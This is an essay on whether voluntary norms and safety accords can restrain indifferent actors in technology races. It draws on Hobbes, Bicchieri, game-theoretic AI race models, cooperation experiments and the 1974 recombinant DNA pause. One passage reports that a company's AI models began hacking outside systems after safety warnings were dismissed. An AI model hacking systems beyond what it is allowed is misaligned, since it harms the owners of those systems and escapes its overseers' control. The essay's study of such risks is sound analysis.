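# Whether moral norms can restrain actors who are willing to ignore them in a technology race

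## What it means for a norm to restrain someone

Scientists, companies and governments sometimes promise to hold back a technology they think is dangerous, without giving anyone the power to punish those who break the promise. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a safety accord that President Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But those most likely to do serious harm with a technology, through recklessness, ambition or hostility, also seem least likely to heed a moral appeal. The promise would then restrain only people who were going to be careful anyway, and might leave them behind. How serious this problem is depends on how norms change conduct, and some of the ways they do so don't require the person being restrained to have a conscience.

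### Terms and types of actor

A moral norm is a shared expectation about what one ought to do, upheld by conscience and the disapproval of others rather than by legal penalties. A voluntary accord is a public promise by several actors to follow stated rules, with no legal duty to keep them. A law differs from both because a state can enforce it with formal penalties. A sanction is any penalty that others impose for breaking a norm, from a damaged reputation or a lost grant to a fine or prison, so a norm can carry sanctions long before it becomes law. In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) includes gossip, open censure, ostracism and dishonour among the sanctions, and adds that some norms are not enforced at all.

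A norm can exist while people break it. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity, and they look for evidence of it in the excuses people make. Their example is the United States explaining why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, an explanation it would not have needed to give if there were no norm against mines.

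Actors differ in why they follow a norm. A convinced actor follows it because it thinks the norm is right, whatever others do. A conditional cooperator follows it as long as it believes enough others do. An indifferent actor doesn't care about the norm itself and breaks it whenever that is to its advantage. Such an actor need not be malicious. A company that pollutes until fines and bad press would cost it more than filters is indifferent to the norm against polluting.

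Actors who are equally indifferent to a norm can differ in how much they stand to lose by breaking it. A legitimate developer works in the open and can lose the trust of its staff, customers, investors, funders or regulators, so a breach could ruin it even if it cares nothing for the norm. A secret weapons laboratory with a state budget has few such people to worry about.

### Five routes from a norm to conduct

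A norm restrains someone most directly through their conscience, but this works only on people who accept the norm, and even they do not reliably act on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) reports mixed evidence on whether people's own beliefs about right and wrong predict their actions. It cites a 1969 study of discrimination by Warner and DeFleur, in which people's beliefs about what society expected of them mattered more than their own views of what was right.

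That finding suggests that norms can also restrain people through their beliefs about what others will do and approve of. These beliefs matter most to conditional cooperators, who may be the majority in many professions. An indifferent actor also watches what others do, but concludes that if everyone else is holding back, the reward for going ahead alone may be larger.

An actor that violates a norm can also lose reputation, staff, customers or funds because other people believe in the norm. An engineer might resign, a foundation might withdraw a grant, or a hospital might buy from another supplier. These losses can hurt even a violator that feels no shame, but only if it depends on these people and they find out about the violation.

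A closely related restraint is to deny the actor something it needs, such as materials, equipment, data or a partner's skill. This can stop a violator that has no reputation left to protect, if it cannot make the missing thing itself. In Finnemore and Sikkink's example, states could coordinate near-universal sanctions on Iraq and intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because they had already written norms against biological and chemical weapons into international rules.

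The last way a norm can restrain someone is by becoming law. Written rules settle what counts as a violation, which people often dispute while the norm is informal, and they can attach penalties that even an actor indifferent to the norm has to consider. But making a norm into law takes time, and the law reaches only those whom some authority can detect and punish.

A moral norm can restrain actors who don't care about it, but only if other people take the norm seriously enough to impose losses on those actors, deny them resources or use the law against them.

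### Hobbes and the Foole

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes has a character called the Foole question why someone with no regard for a promise should keep it. The Foole, who appears in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*, accepts that people make covenants and that breaking them can fairly be called "injustice". But he asks whether injustice might sometimes be reasonable, particularly when it wins a prize so great that the winner can ignore "not only the dispraise, and revilings, but also the power of other men".

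Hobbes answers that breaking a covenant is never reasonable, and gives two reasons. First, a gamble that can be expected to end in one's own destruction is unwise even if it happens to succeed. Second, nobody in a world without a common ruler can survive on his own strength, so everyone needs confederates. A man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks such breaches reasonable, so others will accept or keep him as a confederate only by mistake, and he cannot sensibly stake his life on their mistakes. Hobbes adds that an attempt to seize a throne will probably fail, and that success would teach others to do the same to the new king.

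Hobbes also limits his reply to the Foole to cases where one party has already done its part, or where some power can make the other perform. Mutual promises with no security on either side are, he writes, "no covenants". A voluntary accord between rivals begins without such security. The Foole's question applies once one of them has held back to its own disadvantage and the others must decide whether to follow.

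Vanderschraaf (2009), in *The Invisible Foole*, expresses the reply as a calculation. Suppose two parties expect to deal with each other *m* times, and each dealing is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both kept it. Each side gets 1 per dealing if both keep the agreement and 0 if both break it. Someone who cheats a trusting partner gets 1 + *g*, where *g* is the extra gain from cheating. If the partner then refuses all further cooperation, the cheat gets nothing afterwards. Cheating at the start therefore brings a total of 1 + *g*, while mutual cooperation throughout brings each side *m*, so keeping the agreement is better when *m* is greater than 1 + *g*. The same reasoning extends to a community in which everyone refuses to cooperate with known cheats.

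By this inequality, cheating is the better choice if the prize *g* is large enough or if the parties expect few further dealings, so Hobbes's reply fails in those cases. A decisive breach meets both conditions, since it brings a huge gain and leaves the winner with little need of anyone's future goodwill. Vanderschraaf adds that the threat does not deter cheating where others do not punish it, either because they cooperate with everybody regardless or because nobody was cooperating to begin with.

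Secrecy also defeats the reply. Vanderschraaf imagines the Foole wearing the ring from Plato's *Republic*, which makes him invisible, so that he can break covenants while someone else takes the blame. Reputation can deter cheats only if the community knows who they are. Vanderschraaf (2007), in *Covenants and reputations*, simulated a community whose members relied only on private communication, and found that reputation could not effectively deter them from breaking covenants. One problem with gossip is that a cheat can falsely accuse his victims. Credit bureaus and other public records make the threat credible by giving everyone the same information.

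Two arguments partly answer the invisible Foole. The first is that his ring may fail one day, and a community can reserve its harshest treatment, permanent exclusion, for those it finds to have cheated in secret. The second is that repeated anonymous cheating may lead people to stop trusting anyone, which would end the cooperation he exploits. Vanderschraaf calls both inconclusive because nothing guarantees that people will respond so severely. The loss of general trust is an especially weak deterrent to someone who expects to win before it happens.

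Hobbes's argument also depends on a premise from two chapters earlier in *Leviathan*, that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest by a secret plot or in league with others. An actor strong enough to do without partners escapes the threat of exclusion. States come nearer to that position than individuals do, and Hobbes partly concedes this. He writes in the same chapter that rulers stand towards one another in a "posture of war", yet their subjects keep working and are spared the misery of individuals without a government. Exclusion therefore threatens a large state with its own laboratories and money much less than it threatens Hobbes's lone man. A company that hires from a small pool of specialists is more vulnerable to exclusion than such a state.

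### Norms as expectations

Bicchieri's account fits the larger number of people who would rather keep to a rule but do not want to be the only ones, whereas Hobbes treats everyone as calculating their own survival. She defines a rule as a social norm in a population if enough members know of it and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must expect enough others to follow it, which she calls an empirical expectation, and believe that enough others think they ought to follow it, which she calls a normative expectation. Some people also need to believe that they may be punished for breaking it.

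People prefer to follow a norm only if enough others do, so a norm can exist while hardly anyone follows it. Each person has a private threshold for how many others are enough, and acts on a guess about whether that many will comply. Two laboratories that would both prefer to hold back may race because each wrongly expects the other to race.

Bicchieri uses the term "moral norm" only for rules that people keep unconditionally, such as the rule against killing, so she would class many pledges of restraint as social norms. In practice, such pledges combine both kinds of norm. A biologist may refuse an experiment on principle, while her institute refuses only as long as rival institutes do.

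For people who hold the conditional preference, the norm turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each side prefers to keep the agreement if the other does and to break it otherwise. Bicchieri stresses that some people never make this switch. A follower of the norm therefore can't be sure whether a stranger is a fellow follower or someone who still sees only a chance to exploit. She cooperates if she thinks the stranger is likely enough to be a follower, lowers her estimate when she meets a breach, and may then stop cooperating herself. One indifferent actor can therefore do damage beyond its own breach by convincing conditional cooperators that no one else will cooperate.

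The visibility of conduct also affects how well a norm restrains people. Bicchieri suggests that norms about private behaviour may last longer than others because nobody sees how often people break them, and may then decay very quickly once people learn how common violations are. People can also avoid a norm without breaking it. The Ik, starving hunter-gatherers studied by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help that would oblige them to return the favour. A developer avoids a norm in a similar way when it insists that its project falls just outside the definition of the forbidden work.

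### How norms spread, and whether states follow them

Finnemore and Sikkink describe the life of an international norm in three stages. In the first, emergence, committed people whom they call norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments to adopt the norm. One of their examples is Henry Dunant, the Swiss banker who helped found the Red Cross after seeing the battle of Solferino. If enough governments agree, the second stage, a cascade, begins. Other governments quickly adopt the norm, partly to look legitimate to their own citizens, partly to conform, and partly because leaders want to think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalization, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Professional training contributes to this, as when medical schools teach doctors to put life above all else.

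Finnemore and Sikkink find that a norm rarely moves from emergence to cascade before about a third of states have adopted it. It took more than eighty years, from 1848 to 1930, for twenty states to adopt women's suffrage, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink admit that nobody has a theory of why this tipping happens, and many norms never reach that point.

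Whether a norm works depends on which states adopt it as well as how many. Some states are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. The ban on anti-personnel mines spread in 1997 although the United States refused to join, and Petrova argues that great-power opposition can even help a new norm start to spread. A mine ban does some good in every country that keeps it. If a single developer could use a technology to cause a catastrophe, every developer near the front of the race is critical, and widespread adoption by the others may not protect anyone.

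Realists, who explain international relations by power and interest, have a more basic doubt. They argue that states, with no government above them, follow a norm when it suits them and drop it when it does not, so the norm itself explains little. Constructivists, who hold that shared ideas help to make states what they are, reply that norms partly shape what a government takes its interest to be. Dunant's colleagues had to persuade commanders that sparing the wounded was compatible with winning wars, but later governments came to treat sparing them as part of being a respectable state.

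The American use of land mines in Korea supports both sides of this argument. The norm against mines had enough influence that the United States explained why it kept using them, but not enough to outweigh a military need. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that norms and interests aren't really alternatives, since an actor may follow a norm because it wants approval. That seems right, but only for actors that want approval. Constructivists think that what an indifferent actor wants can be changed, but the history of suffrage suggests that this can take generations.

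### What a race changes

A technology race makes restraint harder because being first can bring an exceptional prize. In Vanderschraaf's terms, *g* is large, and winning may end the series of dealings in which others could have retaliated. According to Basu's report, in late September 2026 Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

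Breaches are also hard to see. Work on a dangerous organism or a powerful model can happen in an ordinary-looking building, and much of it is also needed for permitted projects. Bicchieri points out that fear of punishment and the wish to please both fade when nobody is watching, so the norm then restrains only those who accept it as legitimate. Even when a company is under constant press attention, outsiders may learn of a problem late. Basu describes a newspaper report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, but the report came out only after the hacking had started.

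The sociologist James Coleman, as summarised by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that norms arise where an activity harms others and the person responsible does not bear the harm. A technology race fits that description, but the people who would suffer from an escaped pathogen or an uncontrolled AI system are mostly strangers to the developers. They have no contract to cancel or grant to withdraw, so somebody with leverage has to act on their behalf. Like the cheated party in Hobbes's story, a developer whose rival breaks an accord has a reason to retaliate, but the easiest way to do so is to speed up its own work, which adds to the danger for everyone outside the race.

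## When a pledge changes behaviour in a race: models and experiments

A developer that sees a rival break an accord may speed up in response, depending on what it stands to lose by staying careful. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this choice simply enough to work through by hand.

### A race between two developers

Two developers race through a fixed number of steps to win a large prize, such as control of a new market. At each step, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Unsafe work skips precautions and goes *s* times as fast, but a developer that always works unsafely has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has won. The faster developer takes the whole prize, and if both finish together they split it. Developers also earn money from sales along the way and pay for precautions. The calculations below leave out both amounts because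 they are small compared with the prize. In the short race that Han and colleagues simulate, the prize comes to 100 per step, sales to 4 and the cost of precautions to 1.

The payoffs below are averages per step, counting the prize per step as 1. Two safe developers get 1/2 each. An unsafe developer with a safe rival always finishes first, in 1/*s* of the time a safe developer needs, so it averages *s* per step if it escapes disaster, or (1 − *p*)*s* allowing for the risk. Two unsafe developers average (1 − *p*)*s*/2 each. A safe developer with an unsafe rival gets 0, even if the rival's project ends in disaster.

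Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when 1/2 > (1 − *p*)*s*/2, that is, when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*. Even then, developers may still not work safely. Han and colleagues simulate 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. Safe work tends to spread in such a population if it earns more than unsafe work against a rival equally likely to do either. This requires 1/2 + 0 > (1 − *p*)*s* + (1 − *p*)*s*/2, that is, *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

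If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work, these thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone, where all the developers would be better off working safely but end up working unsafely because they copy whoever is succeeding. Above 0.78, the danger to themselves is enough to make developers careful, and a pledge adds little.

When the probability of disaster, *p*, is below 0.33, unsafe work is the better outcome for everyone in the model, because the model includes only the developers' winnings. Han and colleagues also tested a version in which the racers share the setback, and the thresholds for a short race stayed the same. But neither version includes people outside the race. If a disaster also harmed them, safe work would be better for society at lower values of *p*, while the developers' incentives would not change. The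 range in which society needs restraint is therefore wider than the model's dilemma zone, and it may be much wider for a technology that could kill many people outside the race.

### Two worked examples

The table shows these payoffs for a race in which unsafe work is twice as fast (*s* = 2). The numbers are calculated from the model and are not estimates of the risk of any real technology.

| A developer's choice and its rival's | Payoff | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.8 |
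|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe against safe | (1 − *p*)*s* | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Both safe | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both unsafe | (1 − *p*)*s*/2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Safe against unsafe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At *p* = 0.6 the race is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer gets more from unsafe work whether its rival is safe (0.8 rather than 0.5) or unsafe (0.4 rather than 0). A pledge with no consequence for breaking it leaves these payoffs the same, so it changes nothing for an indifferent actor. If anything, such an actor would like its rival to make a pledge and keep it, because it gets 0.8 by working unsafely while its rival is safe.

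Breaking the pledge against a safe rival gains a developer 0.3, so an expected penalty above 0.3 is enough to deter a developer that trusts its rival. One that expects its rival to cheat needs an expected penalty above 0.4. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If others would discover only half of all breaches, the penalty has to exceed 0.6 to deter the developer that trusts its rival. If they would discover a third, it has to exceed 0.9, which is more than the developer could expect to win by cheating.

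At *p* = 0.8 the same race is an assurance game. Safe work now has a higher payoff than unsafe work against a safe rival (0.5 versus 0.4), but still has a lower one against an unsafe rival (0 versus 0.2). If a developer thinks its rival will work safely with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 0.5*q* from safe work and 0.4*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) from unsafe work, so safe work is better when *q* is greater than 2/3.

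A norm without any penalty can change a developer's behaviour here by changing what it believes its rival will do. A developer that sees even odds of its rival working safely expects 0.25 from safe work and 0.3 from unsafe work, so it chooses unsafe work. This is also why imitation still favours unsafe work at *p* = 0.8, just below the threshold of 0.83. A credible norm that raised the developer's confidence in its rival from a half to three quarters would lead it to choose safe work. This holds even for an actor indifferent to the norm, because once it trusts its rival to work safely, its expected payoff is higher from safe work than from unsafe work.

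The same dependence on belief makes the restraint fragile. Evidence that the rival is cheating, or a reputation for cheating whenever it can, lowers *q* below 2/3, and the developer goes back to racing. Even a small expected penalty of 0.1 would make this less likely by lowering the confidence needed from 2/3 to 1/3, although it would achieve nothing at *p* = 0.6.

### Shared disasters and larger races

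In this model, a developer that loses the race has nothing more to lose, so a rival's disaster does it no harm. A real catastrophe might hurt both developers, whoever caused it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even this would not stop a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Each side would suffer the catastrophe whether it raced or waited, so the fear of coming second determines its choice. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, arguing that the benefits of racing may be smaller than they look and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

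Adding a shared loss to the first worked example helps show where the disagreement lies. Suppose *p* is 0.6 and any disaster reduces each developer's payoff by a further *D*. Against a safe rival, unsafe work now has a payoff of 0.8 − 0.6*D* and safe work still has a payoff of 0.5, so a developer does better by working safely if *D* is greater than 0.5. A large shared loss therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

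Against an unsafe rival, the answer depends on whether a second reckless project adds to the danger. If the chance of disaster stays at 0.6 when both race, the extra loss *D* cancels out, and racing is still better by 0.4. If each project has an independent 0.6 chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster rises to 0.84 when both race, and holding back alone becomes worthwhile once *D* exceeds about 1.7. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) examines thresholds of this kind in a model of two states, and relates them to the size of the leader's advantage and the cost of losing control of a superintelligent system.

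More developers make restraint harder. At *p* = 0.8, two safe developers get 0.5 each, which is more than the 0.4 that either could win by cheating. Three safe developers get only a third each, so cheating is again the better choice and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint is also harder in larger groups in Han and colleagues' simulations, because these groups are more likely to include an unsafe developer, who then beats all the safe ones. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' related result that dividing an industry's resources among more developers shifts more of those resources towards speed.

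The developers in these examples are also identical, unlike real ones. A company far behind may see a gamble as its only chance, while the leader has more reason to be careful, so an accord designed for an average member could fail because of its weakest one.

### Pledges with a penalty

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds pledges to the same race. Each developer can pledge beforehand to work safely, but the pledge takes effect only if its rival pledges too. If a developer breaks the pledge, either its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A rival that punishes also loses some speed. Developers that refuse to pledge go unpunished whatever they do.

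The simulated developers choose among five strategies. Some race without pledging, and others work safely without pledging. Among those that pledge, some cheat, some keep their word without punishing cheats, and some keep their word and punish cheats. The honest pledgers work unsafely when a rival refuses to pledge.

When unsafe work is one and a half times as fast as safe work and the risk is low, most developers end up refusing to pledge and racing. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, developers that pledge, keep their word and punish cheats take over. At still higher risk, the most common strategy is to work safely without a pledge.

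Refusing isn't the winning strategy in the dilemma zone, even though refusers escape all punishment. The payoffs for *p* = 0.6 suggest why. A refuser that races gets only 0.4 against an honest pledger, because the pledger also races. It can get 0.8 from a developer that works safely without pledging, but so can an honest pledger, which races against anyone outside the pledge. Two honest pledgers get 0.5 each. A cheat gets 0.8 minus the penalty, so it does worse than they do if the penalty is above 0.3. The pledge attracts even indifferent developers because the penalty outweighs the gain from cheating and refusers can't exploit those who pledge.

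But the pledgers protect themselves from a refuser by working unsafely, which is what the pledge was meant to prevent. In the model this does limited damage because developers race in pairs, so two pledgers can work safely while a refuser races someone else. If all the developers are in one race, a single capable refuser could lead every pledger to abandon its precautions.

The result also depends on how well the punishment works. In the main simulations, punishment cuts a cheat's speed by 1, from 1.5 to 0.5, which leaves it behind a safe rival moving at 1. If punishing slows the safe rival by 0.3, to 0.7, the rival still wins. If punishing slows the rival by 1, it stops, and in those simulations some of the cheats survive. When an institution does the punishing, cutting a cheat's speed by only 0.5 produces less safe work in the dilemma zone than cutting it by 1.

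Few companies can slow a competitor down at will. Han and colleagues suggest that developers could instead damage the cheat's public reputation, but their earlier model gives reason to doubt that this is enough in a short race. In that model, others may discover unsafe work at any step, and the developer then loses its sales for that step. Even with a 50% chance of discovery at each step, unsafe work still took over when *p* was 0.6 and unsafe work was one and a half times as fast as safe work. Losing all later sales as well made no difference in a short race, because sales were small compared with the prize. In a long race, where sales matter more than a distant prize, discovery deterred unsafe work. To deter a developer near the finish, a bad reputation would therefore have to deprive it of something it needs for speed, such as researchers, computing power or funds.

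Han and colleagues leave refusers unpunished to protect fast innovation where the risk is low. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) compares this approach with punishing all unsafe work. Blanket punishment also reduces unsafe work in the dilemma zone, but it suppresses risk-taking where the risk is low, which is a loss in the model. This argument for leaving refusers unpunished is much weaker if work that carries little risk for the developer can still seriously harm other people.

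### How people respond to each other's restraint

Experiments can show how common the strategies that the models assign to their players are among people. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, put 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each member. If all four gave everything, each ended with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody gave anything. But a student who gave nothing while the other three gave everything ended with 44.

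Each student filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the others. They played the game once and anonymously, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. Of the 44 students, 22 were conditional cooperators, who gave more the more the others gave. Another 13, about 30%, entered zero throughout. Six gave more as the others' average rose to about half their tokens, and less as it rose further.

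Most of the conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others did, and only four matched them exactly. If everyone tries to give slightly less than the group average, contributions fall from one round to the next, even without free riders. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, also attribute the usual decline of cooperation in repeated games to this imperfect matching. If 30% of developers were free riders too, a random group of six would contain none only about one time in eight. Companies are not grouped at random, and their leaders may be more or less willing to cooperate than students are, but relying on an accord that works only if it has no indifferent member is a large risk.

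Punishment can stop the decline. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran a similar game with 112 students over ten rounds, with and without the chance to punish. After seeing what each group member had given, a student could assign punishment points to any of them. Each point took away 10% of the target's earnings from that round, and the punisher paid from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. A purely selfish student would never pay to punish, so the threat of punishment should have had no effect.

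Students punished anyway, and the less a free rider had given, the more heavily they punished. In groups that changed every round, contributions without punishment fell almost to nothing. With punishment they averaged 58% of the tokens, two to four times as much as without it. Across all groups that could punish, including those whose members stayed together, average contributions ranged from 50% to 95%. Contributions also rise, though by less, when punishment points take no money and only register disapproval. This suggests that disapproval alone restrains some people, and that losing money restrains more.

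The stakes in these experiments were small, with students earning on average about $21 in the contribution-table experiment and about $32 in the punishment experiment. People who give up a few dollars to punish a free rider may not give up a lead worth billions to do the same, and a small fine that changes behaviour in the lab may not do so when the prize is control of an industry. Students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment could also see every contribution and punish free riders at once, whereas a race may be over before anyone discovers a broken pledge.

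*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) comes closer to the situation of rival developers. In it, 338 people played an online race in pairs, and the player who got further won a prize. Unsafe work was one and a half times as fast as safe work. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. A winner who had always worked unsafely faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game, and a winner who had worked unsafely half the time faced half that risk.

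People worked unsafely about as often at a maximum risk of 60% as at 90%, contrary to the prediction Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate test did not predict their choices either, but the rival's last move did. For a player who was level with the rival and had just worked safely, the odds of switching to unsafe work were about 80% higher if the rival had just worked unsafely. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data afterwards, and they warn against reading them as proof of cause and effect. Still, the patterns are consistent with people being conditional cooperators who abandon restraint when a rival does, and they suggest that greater danger to oneself may not prevent this.

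### When knowing more makes things worse

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows that more information can raise the danger when developers respond to what their rivals do. In its model, each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster. All teams have the same level of enmity, from 0 to 1, which measures how much they mind losing. At 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

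According to the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams with enmity 1 and a *μ* of 2 both choose full safety if neither knows its own capability or the other's, so the chance of disaster is 0. If each knows only its own capability, the chance is 33%, because a weak team cuts precautions to make up for its weakness. If each knows both capabilities, the chance is 42%, because a leader with a close rival has to cut precautions to stay ahead, and close rivals are more common than pairs of weak teams.

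In this model, disaster is always least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Making all capabilities public can be safer than letting each team know only its own, if teams mind less about losing and skill matters little compared with taking risks. With enmity and *μ* both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if both teams' capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

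The teams in the model learn how capable their rivals are, not whether their rivals are keeping a promise, so this is not an argument against verification. The teams also choose their safety level only once, so they cannot respond to a breach. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other's progress. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and whenever the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits.

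If the risk is low, the firms cannot keep to the pace of safety research. If it is high, they can, and constant racing is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, both outcomes are possible, much as in an assurance game. In Fudenberg and Koh's example of intermediate risk, the leader slows down until its rival catches up, while the rival never slows. The leader ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. A difference of only about 1.5% is enough for a firm that cares only about profit to reject restraint.

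Firms in the middle range can sustain the slower pace if each threatens to race permanently once the other abandons it. The threat weakens if firms see one another's progress only after a delay, because a cheat can build a lead before its rival responds. If the delay is long enough, the arrangement fails. Openness lets firms react to each other, which can help them keep a promise but can also make a race without one more dangerous. When the risk is high enough, the delay doesn't matter, because holding back is in each firm's own interest.

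Seeing violations can also weaken a norm among people who are not competing. Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022), in *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*, gave 842 students $10 each and gave the same amount to a charity each student had chosen. In each of 20 rounds, starting with fresh money, students could give some of their money to the charity, take some of the charity's, or leave both amounts alone. Other students, surveyed separately, agreed that taking was wrong, yet 42% to 45% of the participants took money in the first round, before they had seen what anyone else did.

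Students who never saw others' choices changed little, taking on average about 5 units more per round than in the first round. Those who saw the choices of others in a small group took about 22 units more. For every unit they saw others take on average, they left their own charity about a quarter of a unit worse off. Seeing others give had no significant effect. Nobody's choice changed anyone else's earnings, so fear of falling behind cannot explain why these students took more, though in a race that fear would add to the effect.

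Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues report in *Observability, Social Proximity, and the Erosion of Norm Compliance*, an earlier version of the study, that compliance eroded because people's beliefs about the norm changed, and that this mainly affected people who had obeyed it at first. Publicity about breaches could therefore do the most harm among the conditional cooperators on whom an accord depends, unless they also see the violator punished.

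A slight sense of belonging to a group prevented most of the damage. In another version, students also learned whether the members of their group had correctly answered a question about when Philadelphia's baseball team last won the World Series. These students took only about 7.5 units more than in the first round, and they now responded to generosity as well as to taking. Bicchieri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a version with meaningless information instead, so receiving any extra information may account for some of the effect. The students also had little money at stake, since only one in each session of 12 to 18 received money based on their choices. But if the effect holds outside the laboratory, researchers who think of themselves as one profession may keep to a norm after a breach that would lead strangers to abandon it.

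## The recombinant DNA pause of 1974 and 1975

Molecular biologists had some of this sense of being one profession in 1974, when eleven of them publicly asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments on DNA. The eleven had no power to punish anyone who carried on. Even so, Cook-Deegan knows of nobody who broke the pause, according to *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission. The known breaches came later, under rules tied to research funding.

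### The experiments and the fear

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often different species. Certain enzymes cut DNA so that the cut ends readily stick to other pieces. A researcher can use them to join a frog gene to a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they multiply. If the researcher then puts the plasmid into the bacterium *E. coli*, the bacteria copy the frog gene too. Biologists call this cloning the gene, and call the plasmid or virus that carries it into the cell a vector.

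Concern about recombinant DNA began with a student project. In 1970 Paul Berg, a molecular biologist at Stanford, suggested that his student Janet Mertz splice SV40, a monkey virus, to a virus that infects bacteria, and put the combination into bacteria. When Mertz described the plan at a summer course in 1971, an instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to talk him out of it, and Berg and Mertz dropped the experiment. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed how to splice genes in bacteria, and scientists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy turned to Berg, who formed a committee.

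The committee's appeal, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974 and became known as the Berg letter. It noted that *E. coli* commonly lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so new DNA put into it might spread widely, with unpredictable effects. The letter asked scientists to put off two types of experiment: giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or new abilities to make toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. It asked only for caution in cloning other animal DNA.

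Berg and his co-signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They wanted the pause to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or found ways to stop such molecules spreading. They also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

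### From a pause to rules

That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. The organizers invited 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of containment.

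| Level | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Risks well understood and expected to be very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New kinds of organism that seem unlikely to be more harmful than the original | Restricted access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | A real possibility of creating something that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, bacteria and vectors that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
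| High | Possible severe harm to workers or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria and vectors |

The most important idea was to use weakened bacteria, because they offered protection even if someone was careless. Participants agreed to share improved strains freely, so that laboratories could follow the rules without having to develop their own. They continued to put off some experiments, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria able to make harmful products.

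The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) first met on the day the conference ended and adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research. The purely voluntary phase had lasted seven months. The NIH issued full guidelines in June 1976.

### Why a request was enough

Many scientists protested against the Berg letter, yet according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the pause was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so nobody could prove this. But an academic biologist had little to gain from breaking the pause in secret. To get credit for an experiment, she had to publish it and say which DNA and which vector she had used, and her readers would include the people who had called for the pause. Vanderschraaf's invisible Foole, by contrast, could keep what he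 took without revealing himself.

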